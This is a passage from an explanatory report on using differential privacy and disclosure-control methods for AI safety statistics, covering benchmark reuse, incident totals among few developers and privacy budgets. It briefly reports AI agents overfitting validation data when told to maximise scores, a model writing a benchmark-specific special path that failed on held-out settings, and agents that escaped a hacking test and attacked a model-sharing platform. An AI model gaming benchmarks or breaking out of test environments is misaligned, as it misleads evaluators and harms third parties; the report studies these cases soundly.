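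In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires. If an evaluator wants 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, and allows ten corrections, their theorem requires about 14 million questions. Writing a separate test for each of the 100 models would take only about 41,500 questions in total. Thresholdout may work well in practice, but the 2015 proof doesn't guarantee that it will for tests of realistic size.

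### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt start from the fact that a competition leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses a margin, such as one point, and keeps a record of the best published score.
2. It scores each new model on the hidden test.
3. If the model beats the record by more than the margin, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
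4. Otherwise it publishes the old record again.

The Ladder adds no noise, so it isn't differentially private. It protects the test set by limiting how much the developer can learn, because it reports a new score only when a submission beats the record by a set margin. With a margin of one point on a 100-point scale, the record can improve at most about 100 times, and all other submissions get the same uninformative reply. At a fixed accuracy, the size of the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

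Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets the margin automatically. It largely withstood the random-answer attack on a test with 4,000 answers. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, the rankings hardly changed. A developer can weaken the protection by entering under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test size the Ladder requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

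Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used an even stricter version that tells the developer only whether a model set a new record. For a 5,000-question test with up to 50 submissions and seven records, they calculate that the first record score is within 2.4 points of the model's true accuracy and the seventh within 4.7, with 95% confidence in all seven. With 1,000 questions, the margins would be about 5 and 10 points. AI research agents that received only this yes-or-no feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

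The Ladder has a serious drawback for public safety statistics. If a new model is less safe than its predecessor, the Ladder repeats the old record, so the public never sees the decline. An evaluator could use it for feedback during development but would still have to publish a separate score for each released model.

### When a test has many criteria

Safety evaluations rarely produce a single score. A report may cover refusals, deception, hacking and many other behaviours, and readers disagree about which matter most. A model that sets no overall record may still set one for readers who care mainly about hacking, and the developer learns more about the test set from each such record.

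In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (September 2026), Allouah and Duchi worked out how large a test set must be when submissions are scored on several criteria. They assume that readers can weight the criteria however they like and want to know the best weighted score so far. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required test size still grows like log k over k submissions. But once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the required size grows like √k in the worst case. This holds even if the evaluator reveals only which model is approximately best.

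The Frontier Ladder extends Blum and Hardt's method to many criteria. For each new model, the evaluator finds the weighting of the criteria under which the model improves most on the results published so far. The evaluator adds noise to that improvement and compares it with a noisy threshold. If the improvement is large enough, the evaluator publishes the model's scores on all criteria with Gaussian noise. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes nothing new. This procedure is differentially private, and the sample size it needs is roughly the theoretical minimum when there are few criteria. With many criteria, the required sample size still grows with √k, where k is the number of criteria.

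Limiting readers to one criterion at a time uses far less of the budget. With a margin of 5 points, the record on each criterion can improve at most 20 times, so ten criteria allow at most 200 improvements. But readers can then no longer ask which model has the best combination of scores.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. They chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each with a fixed random rule for choosing which model answered each question. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. After seeing the feedback, the attacker combined some of the routers by majority vote.

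A "false winner" ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on a separate set. The table shows the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
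| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The attack never produced a router that ranked first on the separate questions. On HELM Lite, multi-criteria feedback revealed about 13,000 routers' scores in an average trial, while single-score feedback almost never revealed any. But single-score rates were also high on the other three benchmarks, so reporting only one score doesn't make a test safe to reuse without limit.

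This is strong evidence that detailed feedback can be exploited, but not an estimate of how often developers are overfitting now. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether ordinary development behaves like their attack. No careful evaluator would score 32,768 submissions from one developer, and the feedback in these attacks had no noise or minimum margin. Requiring an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities reduced false winners to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with a single score.

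A safety evaluator that publishes scores on many criteria should therefore not count on the slow log k growth. The difference between log k and √k hardly matters for a dozen official evaluations a year, but it matters a great deal if a developer's automated systems can request thousands of scores. The privacy loss also depends on whether the criteria share questions. If each criterion has its own questions, changing one question affects only one score, so publishing 20 scores uses no more of the budget than publishing one. If the evaluator instead grades the same answers in 20 ways, the privacy losses from the 20 scores add up.

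### How much harm has reuse done?

Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years with less damage than the worst-case theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new versions of two well-known image tests, built by following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new tests but ranked in almost exactly the same order. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. (2019) compared public Kaggle rankings with final rankings on data that contestants hadn't used, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

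In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose training settings by test score, which is normally against the rules. Across 36,000 models, this raised scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it hardly changed the rankings. On one image benchmark, choosing by test score and choosing by score on a separate validation set gave equally good settings in 48% of runs, almost always the same ones. But each run tried only 30 settings, far fewer than an automated search could.

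There are several plausible reasons for the good record. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that models tend to make similar mistakes, so trying many of them reveals less about the test set than trying many independent ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that attacks are weaker when each question has many possible answers. This gives little protection to safety tests, which often record only whether a model refused or complied.

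Rankings can also stay the same while the scores are misleading, which matters to a regulator that requires a 95% refusal rate. Fregonara and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new ImageNet test, but they attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. A privacy-loss budget wouldn't correct errors caused by such differences.

Automated research gives more cause for concern. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the result at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better on the validation data than on separate data. Agents with neutral instructions and no direct access to the validation data mostly found methods that also worked on new data.

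*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found that gains on a benchmark can fail to carry over to other settings even when models aren't told to cheat. Three frontier models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster, and the search kept each version that beat the previous best. Of 53 programs that ran faster on the measured settings, 16 showed no meaningful gain, ran slower or failed on a setting kept out of the search. Two of the 16 were harmless cases in which the hardware left no room for improvement. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special path for the case the benchmark measured, which made the program eight times as fast there but 10% slower on the held-out setting.

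These programs could see which setting they were running on, and the final check used a different setting rather than another random sample, so adding noise to the scores would not reliably have prevented the failures. A test with thousands of hidden questions might also be harder to exploit. But the result makes older benchmarks less reassuring, because people did most of the searching on them. As AI systems do more of the development work, evaluators have more reason to limit how many scores they give out, even if giving human researchers the same number would have done little harm.

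## Can incident totals hide the contribution of one company among a few?

Only a few companies train frontier models. If a state publishes an incident total for six of them and wants to protect each company, its dataset has six records, far fewer than the thousands of questions a test can have. Agencies that publish business statistics have dealt with this problem for decades, because a single employer can provide most of the jobs in a county.

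### Breweries that can subtract

Nathan Goldschlag, a former Census Bureau economist, explains the problem in a post for the Economic Innovation Group. If a small county has one brewery, publishing the exact number of brewery workers reveals how many people that brewery employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to get the competitor's. With more than two, the agency may still withhold the figure to be safe, and someone who wants to open a brewery there knows less about the market.

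For its County Business Patterns tables, the Bureau multiplied each business's employment by a random number close to 1 before adding the results. The 2026 ban on noise also covers this method. With 20 breweries, most of the errors cancel out, but they cancel much less if one brewery employs half the workers.

Broader categories don't always hide a single firm's figures. Dwork extends the example to two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes only totals that combine two firms. Suppose these are 17 workers in North Bend, 28 in South Bend, 32 in brewing and 13 in bottling. An outsider can't work out the four firms' sizes from these totals, because several answers fit. But the South Bend bottler knows that it has 8 workers, so it can work out that the North Bend bottler has 5, the North Bend brewery 12 and the South Bend brewery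 20.

One more total would let outsiders do the same. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. If the agency also publishes their combined staff of 20, the two private firms must have the other 25 of the 45 workers. The North Bend and brewing totals add up to 49, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each private firm once. Subtracting the private firms' 25 workers leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12.

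### Six developers and a useless total

Suppose six developers report 40, 25, 10, 5, 3 and 2 incidents in a year, or 85 in all. If the state protected single incidents at epsilon = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, but the largest contributor would have a group epsilon of 40, which gives it practically no protection.

To protect companies, the state has to cap how much each one can add to the total. Suppose it chose a cap of 40 before seeing the reports. At epsilon = 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 40 and a standard deviation of about 57. The published total would be within 10 of the true total only 22% of the time, and it would be negative 6% of the time.

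A cap of 10 would reduce the standard deviation to 14, but the capped counts would add up to only 40, and all the missing incidents would come from the two developers that had the most. A larger epsilon doesn't solve the problem either, because with a cap of 40, a standard deviation of 5 requires an epsilon of 11.3, which would let an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 82,000.

Clark, Garfinkel and claffy, in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, find the method poorly suited to industry-wide statistics because there are often few firms, and firms differ from each other much more than people do. In their example, 100 firms each report what fraction of their computers have the latest security patch. At epsilon = 1, the published average is within 3 percentage points of the true average 95% of the time. With six firms, the same calculation gives a margin of 50 points.

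Clark and colleagues also point out a harm that the noise can't prevent even with 100 firms. If the true average is zero, readers will see a figure close to zero and conclude that hardly anyone installed the patch. Every firm's reputation suffers, and no firm can plausibly claim to be an exception. Clark and colleagues recommend looking for questions whose answers can't expose every firm at once, such as how many firms have patched more than half their computers.

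A count of companies also needs less noise than a count of incidents, because one company can change it by at most 1. Three of the six developers had at least ten incidents. At epsilon = 1, the noise added to that count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the released figure could easily be 2 or 5 instead of 3. That is only slightly more informative than the noisy total of 85.

### The p-percent rule

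Statistical agencies traditionally deal with subtraction by checking each total before publishing it. Under the p-percent rule, an agency withholds a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. The greatest danger is usually that the second-largest contributor will estimate the largest. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total passes when

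T − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) · x₁.

The left side is what all the other companies contributed. The second-largest company can subtract its own figure from the total, but the remainder still includes the others' contributions as well as the largest company's.

In the example, the developer with 25 incidents can subtract its own count from the total of 85 to learn that the other five had 60 between them. The largest therefore had at most 60, which is 50% more than its true count of 40. The total passes for any p up to 50, so an agency that used p = 10 would publish the exact total.

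Now suppose the state also wants to publish a count of stolen model weights, and that one developer had nine thefts and another had one. The developer with one theft can subtract it from the published total of 10 and learn that the other had exactly nine. No other developer's thefts obscure the answer, so the count fails for every p above zero.

Readers can recover the withheld 10 by subtraction if the report also gives the total of 85 and a count of 75 for all other incidents. The Census Bureau describes the usual remedy, which is to withhold additional cells. Here the state would have to withhold the 75 too, leaving only the total.

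Suppression can remove much of a publication. It hides about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million statistics in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), a major US source of job data, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025).

The rule also assumes that an attacker has no outside information and can only add and subtract. If the developer with 25 incidents found out that three others had 10, 5 and 3, it could subtract those too. It would then know that the largest developer had at most 42, which is within 5% of the true count, although the agency had calculated a margin of 50%.

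Separate publishers can also undo each other's protection. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics shares the QCEW data with the states and territories, which have their own laws and can publish their own tables. Webb and colleagues warn that combining a federal table with one state's table could expose figures that another state meant to protect. California, New York and Illinois could have the same problem with incident totals. If two of them published exact totals for the same period, but only one state's law covered the largest developer, the totals would be 85 and 45, and subtracting one from the other would reveal that developer's 40 incidents.

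### Weaker guarantees for larger companies

Some researchers have tried to keep the accounting of differential privacy while accepting that a large company can't be hidden. In *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023) let the privacy loss depend on the record. The publisher announces a function P that gives the maximum privacy loss, rho, for every possible record. A company can look up its own rho, but outsiders can't do so without knowing its confidential figure.

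Their method splits large records into pieces. In the six-developer example, with at most five incidents per piece, the 40 incidents become eight pieces, the 25 become five, the 10 become two, and each of the other developers remains a single piece. The publisher then adds Gaussian noise to the total as if every piece were a separate company. With a standard deviation of 10, one piece has a rho of 25/(2 · 100), or 0.125. A company with k pieces is a group of k, so its rho is k² times as large.

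| Incidents | Pieces | Rho | Best guess between this count and zero is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 98% of the time |
| 25 | 5 | 3.1 | 89% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.125 | 60% |

The last column assumes an attacker who knows the other five counts and starts at even odds. The published total is now useful, since it will usually be between about 75 and 95, but the developer with the most incidents has hardly any protection.

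Squared growth produces much larger gaps in privacy loss when companies differ more in size. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a business with 10,000 employees that is split into 1,000 pieces of ten, so its privacy loss is a million times that of a business with five employees. The paper presents methods whose privacy loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of a company's influence on the total. Some apply a flattening function to the total before adding noise, and others add long-tailed noise directly. With logarithmic growth, making a company ten times as large adds a fixed amount to its privacy loss instead of multiplying it by 100.

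Finley and colleagues defend the unequal treatment partly by arguing that large firms have less to lose, since they often have to make public statements about the same figures anyway. Webb and colleagues object that an agency will struggle to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker privacy guarantees than others.

For AI incidents, incentives are also a problem. The developer that searches its records most carefully will probably report the most incidents, so it would get less protection than one that hardly looks.

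### Hiding the exact figure instead of the company

Webb and colleagues start from the fact that a business's existence is rarely a secret. Anyone can see a factory, and Disneyland Resort itself says that it has about 36,000 employees. They therefore try to prevent readers from learning a company's figure too precisely. Their definition, Gaussian Establishment DP, treats two possible values x and y for the same company as close if

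|√x − √y| ≤ γ,

where the publisher chooses γ. Neighbouring datasets D and D′ differ only in that one company's figures change to close ones. For every such pair and every set S of outputs, the release must satisfy

Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(Pr[M(D) ∈ S]) + μ).

This makes telling D from D′ at least as hard as deciding from one random draw whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 is centred at 0 or μ. At μ = 1, an attacker who initially considers D and D′ equally likely can guess correctly at most 69% of the time.

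The square root gives larger companies wider ranges in absolute terms but narrower ones in relative terms. With γ = 0.5, a business with three employees gets a range of 1.5 to 5, and one with 36,000 gets about 35,810 to 36,190. A uniform margin of 10%, which is closer to the p-percent tradition, would give the small business a range of 2.7 to 3.3, which hides nothing, and the large one a range of 32,400 to 39,600, which seems far wider than it needs.

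Webb and colleagues also argue that the square root matches what an attacker could learn in other ways. Someone who polled local residents about where they work could estimate a company's workforce with an error that grows with the square root of its size. This argument is weaker for AI incidents because nobody can poll a random sample of them.

To publish a total under this definition, an agency can:

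1. take the square root of the total;
2. add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of γ/μ;
3. square the result and subtract (γ/μ)² to remove the bias.

This works because moving one company's figure to a close value changes the square root of the total by at most γ. For a true total T, the variance of the published figure is 2(γ/μ)²(2T + (γ/μ)²), so the typical error grows roughly in proportion to the square root of T.

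### The test on US employment data

Webb and colleagues tested this method on confidential QCEW data for one state and one quarter, neither of which they are allowed to name. They also tested a refinement that first makes a noisy estimate of each workplace's size. The noise on a total can then depend on the largest workplace in the group instead of on the total itself. The table shows published employment minus true employment.

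| Figure | Square-root method | Refined method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State total | −6,198 | −118 |
| Median broad industry in the state | −293 | −48 |
| Median county | −252 | −11 |

Both methods were within 3% of the truth for all but the smallest groups. The paper also gives an average county error of −4,331 for the refined method. That is hard to reconcile with a state total that is off by only 118, since the counties should add up to the state, so the medians are probably a better guide than this average.

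The accuracy is impressive, but the overall μ was 2.28, which means an attacker choosing between two close sets of figures for one workplace could be right up to 87% of the time. Even so, Webb and colleagues found that ordinary differential privacy for whole workplaces was much less accurate at a similar μ. On simulated data for New Jersey and Rhode Island, its noise made the figures "fairly useless".

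The refinement helps most when no workplace dominates its group. On the simulated wage data, where single employers account for more of an industry's total, the plain square-root method was more accurate for industries. A group of six developers, one of which has nearly half the incidents, is similar.

### What the square-root method leaves exposed

With γ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the published total for the six developers has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with 57 under ordinary differential privacy. The table shows which counts the guarantee makes hard to tell apart. The last column again assumes an attacker who knows the other five counts.

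| True count | Counts treated as close | Best guess between the true count and zero is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 34–46 | 99% of the time |
| 25 | 21–30 | 93% |
| 10 | 8–13 | 71% |
| 5 | 4–7 | 61% |
| 3 | 2–4 | 57% |
| 2 | 1–3 | 54% |

The method hides whether the largest contributor had 40 incidents or 36, but not that it had many. If the published total happened to be exactly right, a well-informed rival could put that developer's count between about 23 and 59 with 95% confidence. The results are similar to those of the per-record method because both add about the same amount of noise to this total. The two methods differ mainly in the privacy guarantee each company gets.

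The low percentages for the smaller developers depend on the other companies having incidents. If the other five had none, an attacker could tell two incidents from zero 92% of the time. This is a serious weakness for safety statistics because a developer may want to hide whether it had any incident at all, whereas an employer doesn't mind readers knowing that it has employees.

Webb and colleagues' framework lets the publisher combine two kinds of protection. A state could require that any change of up to five incidents at one company also be hard to detect. The noise would stay the same for totals above 25. Below that, its standard deviation would be about 5, and an attacker could tell the two incidents from zero only 58% of the time. But the noise would also hide a true total of two, and official totals under the current state laws may well be that small.

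Repeated releases weaken the protection here too. The combined μ for several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. If three states each published the same total with independent noise at μ = 1, the combined μ would be 1.73, and an attacker could distinguish 40 incidents from 34 up to 81% of the time, compared with 69% with a single release. Webb and colleagues show how to do this calculation even when publishers choose different settings.

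### Incidents that people already recognise

California's report will contain "anonymized and aggregated" information, but removing a company's name does little to hide its identity if the incident is well known. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' 2026 break-ins themselves, and Schneier (2026) covered the Hugging Face attack in a newsletter that named OpenAI. If an annual report described agents that escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing models, many readers would recognize the developer.

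Repeating what a company has already disclosed does little harm, but adding a new detail can. If the entry also mentioned that the developer took nine days to notice the attack, readers could connect that fact to OpenAI, just as if the state had named the company. Adding noise can't protect a written description, so the agency has to leave out the new detail or accept that it is publishing a fact about an identifiable company.

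Categories can also identify companies. Suppose only one of the six developers lets people download its models' weights. A count of incidents involving downloadable models is then that developer's count, even in a table of anonymous totals. Enough noise to hide the company would make the figure worthless, so the state should combine the category with another.

Companies can also expose each other by publishing their own counts. The developer with two incidents might not want to share the blame for 85, and could publish its count to show that it did well. If the developers with 3, 5 and 10 did the same, readers could subtract all four counts from an exact total and learn that the remaining two had 65 between them. Each of those two could then calculate the other's count exactly, as the two breweries could. The p-percent rule would have approved the total before the companies published their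 counts.

The noise-based guarantees are more robust because they already account for an attacker who knows every other company's figure, so the percentages in the tables above wouldn't get worse if the other developers published everything. But a company's own earlier statements or leaks from its staff can still narrow down its count.

### Adding up figures without collecting them

Companies may also worry about giving anyone their figures. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other or to a central collector. Researchers at MIT used it in SCRAM, a platform on which firms could pool encrypted information about their cyber defences and losses.

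In a simple version, each of the six developers splits its count into six random-looking numbers between 0 and 999 that add up to the count, ignoring the thousands. The developer with 40 incidents might choose 312, 905, 77, 640, 518 and 588, which add up to 3,040. Each developer keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the other five, then adds up the six numbers it now holds and announces the sum. The six sums add up to the total of 85, again ignoring the thousands, and no developer has seen another's count. SCRAM used encryption instead, for the same purpose.

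The calculation keeps each developer's count private, but the total can still reveal information about those counts. The developer with 25 incidents can subtract them from the total of 85 and learn that the others had 60 combined, and any five developers that share their counts can work out the sixth's. The calculation also doesn't stop a developer from entering a false count.

Secure computation would add little to the state reporting systems, because the agencies receive the individual incident reports anyway and need the details to respond. It would be more useful for a voluntary total among companies that don't trust a common collector, or for a total across governments that can't share their reports. The participants could also generate noise inside the calculation, so that nobody sees the exact total. But they would need as much noise as a trusted agency would, with a standard deviation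 of 57 at epsilon = 1 and a cap of 40.

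## What would a budgeted release rule have to specify?

Hiding one user among millions takes very little noise, while hiding one company among six takes so much that the total becomes useless, so no single epsilon could serve both purposes. A release rule therefore needs a separate privacy budget for each kind of protected unit, and someone has to write down the terms of each budget before the first release.

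### The terms of an account

The table gives possible terms for a hypothetical developer with 200 million users. Every month, the developer publishes 20 counts of its users, such as the number who showed signs of a mental health emergency. Every quarter, an outside evaluator runs the developer's latest model on 1,000 hidden questions, grades the same answers in five different ways, and publishes a score for each.

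| What the rule states | Monthly user counts | Quarterly test scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected unit | One user, with everything they do in a year | One test question |
| Most that one unit can change | 1 in each of 20 counts | 0.1 points in each of 5 scores |
| Cap | rho = 0.06 | rho = 0.10 |
| Period | Calendar year | Life of the question |
| Who sets the cap | A state agency, after public comment | The same agency |
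| Who adds the noise | An independent curator | The evaluator |
| What happens when the budget runs out | No new figures until January | The evaluator replaces the questions |

A single release can count against both the privacy budget for users and the one for test questions. If the evaluator turned real conversations into test questions, for example, each score would depend on users as well as on questions. The model has no privacy budget of its own, because a budget tight enough to hide the model would also hide whether it is safe.

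The size of the cap is a policy choice. Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) argues that accountable officials should decide how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable, and that statisticians should find the method that meets that target with the least loss of usefulness. Safety statistics add another reason not to let the publisher choose the cap. The Census Bureau's committee mostly heard from people who wanted more accuracy, and it raised the budget. A developer with bad results instead has an incentive to choose a very small budget, which protects its users but also blurs its results.

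The rule should also specify which figures take priority. Otherwise a developer could use up the privacy budget on flattering statistics and then say it has none left for the others.

### Filters and odometers

The usual composition rules assume that the publisher fixes the noise in every release beforehand. But if the count of emergencies jumps in May, the agency may ask for a more accurate figure in June, so the June noise depends on the May figure. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that the existing theorems didn't cover this case. Those theorems let later questions depend on earlier answers, but they required the number of releases and the epsilon and delta of each to be fixed in advance.

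Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter halts the series before the total loss exceeds a cap set at the start. A privacy odometer has no cap, but after each release it gives an upper limit on the loss so far. With high probability, all of these limits are correct.

Adding the epsilons works for both filters and odometers. However the releases unfold, the odds can't grow by more than exp(the sum of the epsilons actually used), and a filter keeps that sum under the cap. Advanced composition gives a tighter bound, under which the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. This bound holds with high probability for a plan fixed in advance, but someone who can decide when to stop can wait until the privacy loss happens to exceed it. Rogers and colleagues found a filter that matches advanced composition apart from constant factors, and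 proved that an odometer sometimes can't. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later improved both tools.

Accounting in rho avoids most of this trouble. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists zCDP among the kinds of accounting for which using a filter does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The publisher adds up the rhos and stops before the sum passes the cap, and the guarantee holds however the publisher chose the releases.

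More exact accounting, like Su and colleagues' recalculation of the census loss, suits a fixed plan better than a live filter. It tracks the distribution of possible losses instead of a single number. Unlike single numbers, distributions can't always be ranked, since one release might often reveal a little and another might rarely reveal a lot. A publisher who picks between such releases after seeing earlier results can exceed the intended limit. Regehr and colleagues prove that an exact filter works for every budget only if all permitted combinations of releases can be ranked from less to more revealing, which rules out nearly all realistic cases. The overrun is limited, but a regulator can avoid it by keeping the account in rho and converting to epsilon only for its reports.

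### Several budgets at once

A single cap on everything an organisation publishes tends to be too large to guarantee much privacy, but a separate cap on each release ignores how the releases combine. *DPolicy* (Küchler, Viand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models whose training data either both include a certain person or both leave them out. If attacking either model alone would make an attacker 75% sure that the person is included, attacking both makes the attacker 90% sure, because the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1.

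DPolicy is software that enforces many budgets together. Each of its rules has a protected unit, a budget and a description of the releases it covers. The publisher labels every proposed release with the data it uses, and the software rejects the release if it would break any rule that applies. The invented developer could have one rule for a user's total privacy loss over the year, a stricter one for each month, and another for figures about mental health. The mental health rule would stop the developer from using most of a large yearly budget on one sensitive fact.

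Küchler and colleagues use the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to explain why the period matters. The foundation publishes daily page-view statistics with a rho of 0.015 for everything one user does in a day. Treating a month as a group of 31 days raises rho to 31² × 0.015, or 14.4. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 42 at delta = 10⁻⁶. The foundation counts at most 10 views per user per day. If it also counted at most 70 per month, the equivalent of seven full days, the monthly rho would fall to 7² × 0.015, or 0.735.

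Both monthly figures are upper limits calculated without considering how the statistics are made. If each day's statistics use only that day's views and fresh noise, the daily losses add up to 31 × 0.015, or 0.465. Two people could therefore honestly report 14.4 and 0.465 for the same releases, so the rule has to state the conversion method as well as the period.

### How to judge a claimed guarantee

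The NIST guidelines help outsiders evaluate a publisher's claim that its statistics are differentially private. Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and the protected unit just below it. The lower layers cover the algorithms, whether the software implements them correctly, security, access to the raw data, assumptions about whom to trust, and how the publisher collects data. Each part depends on the ones beneath it, so a small epsilon gives little protection if many employees can open the raw files. The final version of March 2025 keeps the pyramid.

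Near and Darais suggest testing whether the protected unit is adequate by writing down two situations an attacker would like to tell apart. In their example, a customer bought either fewer than 30 pumpkin spice lattes in a month or more than 200. If the protected unit is a single purchase, the two datasets aren't neighbours, so the guarantee doesn't cover the difference. For a chatbot, the two situations might be a user who mentioned suicide once and one who mentioned it every day, and a guarantee for single messages wouldn't cover that difference either.

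Near and Darais also want publishers to state the original parameters along with any converted ones. Otherwise a developer could make a release look more private by choosing a large delta and reporting only epsilon.

NIST's guidelines are meant as a first step towards standards and certification, and they don't settle how large the budget should be. When NIST released the final version, co-author Gary Howarth said that publishers have to answer that question every time they use differential privacy.

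### One year of accounts

The invented developer's user counts get Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50. One user can change each of the 20 counts by 1, so the combined sensitivity is √20 and each month uses a rho of 20/(2 · 50²), or 0.004. Twelve months use 0.048 of the 0.06 cap, which leaves 0.012 in reserve.

The rule adds noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point to each test score. One question can change each of the five scores by 0.1 points, so each set of scores uses 5 · 0.1²/(2 · 1²), or 0.025, of the privacy budget. The cap of 0.10 allows four sets.

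Two unplanned events follow. In July the developer releases a new model, and the evaluator publishes an extra set of scores for it. In August the developer improves its software for classifying conversations and wants to publish revised counts for January to June. With the usual noise, the revisions would use a rho of 6 × 0.004 = 0.024, but only 0.012 is available if the monthly counts are to continue until December. The filter rejects the request. The developer tries again with half the rho for each revised month, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to 71, and the filter accepts.

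| End of | Releases since the previous row | Users, running rho | Questions, running rho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Three months of counts, one set of scores | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| June | Three months of counts, one set of scores | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| July | One month of counts, extra scores for the new model | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| August | One month of counts, six revised months | 0.044 | 0.075 |
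| September | One month of counts, one set of scores | 0.048 | 0.100 |
| December | Three months of counts, one set of scores on new questions | 0.060 | Old questions 0.100, new questions 0.025 |

The users' rho of 0.06 converts to an epsilon of about 2.4 at delta = 10⁻¹⁰. An attacker who knew everyone else's data and had to choose between two equally likely histories for one user would be right at most 57% of the time. Counts would typically be off by about 50, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but would make a count of 40 useless.

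The extra scores in July used the share of the question account meant for December, so the evaluator has to write 1,000 new questions or skip the December scores. If it writes new questions, readers can't compare the December scores with earlier ones, because a worse result could come from a worse model or a harder test.

### New models and new years

A new model doesn't justify a new budget if the users or questions carry over, because budgets are tracked for users and questions. In July only the model was new, so the existing budgets still applied. If every version got a new budget, a developer could publish as many scores on the same questions as it liked by releasing minor updates.

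The evaluator could avoid the break in December by replacing 250 of the 1,000 questions every quarter. Once this system was running, the evaluator would use each question for four quarters and retire it at a rho of 0.10. The series could continue indefinitely, and any two consecutive tests would have 750 questions in common. An extra set of scores, as in July, would still mean retiring questions early. A reworded copy of an old question shouldn't count as new, because a score on the copy reveals much the same information as another score on the original.

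Küchler and colleagues describe a similar system for people, in which the publisher removes users from the data when their privacy budgets run out and replaces them with new users. This works badly for safety statistics. If the data left out everyone who had used a chatbot for more than a year, the figures would miss harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence.

Resetting users' budgets every January keeps everyone in the data but weakens the privacy promise, as starting a new budget every week does. A cap of 0.06 that resets each year allows a total rho of 0.6 for someone who uses the chatbot for ten years. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 8, and an attacker's best guess would be right up to 71% of the time. This may be acceptable if the developer discloses it, but the developer can't call 0.06 a lifetime cap.

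To keep a lifetime cap with no end date, the developer would have to shrink the yearly share. If it halved rho every year, the total would never exceed twice the first year's share. But the noise would grow by 41% a year and would be 32 times as large after ten years.

### Facts that need exact publication

The rule should list the facts that are too important to publish with added noise, and require the developer or agency to publish them exactly. At epsilon = 1, even the most accurate differentially private answer to whether a model had crossed a risk threshold would be wrong 27% of the time. The list might include any incident that kills someone, any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any model that crosses a threshold in its developer's safety policy.

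Facts published exactly have no finite epsilon and stay outside the budget, as the exact state populations did in the 2020 census. Near and Darais point out that an exact release doesn't weaken the guarantee for the noisy figures but isn't protected by it. Somebody has to assess the risks of the exact release separately. The publisher can adjust the noisy figures to agree with the exact ones without using any budget. For example, if it has announced three deaths, it can raise a noisy count from two to three.

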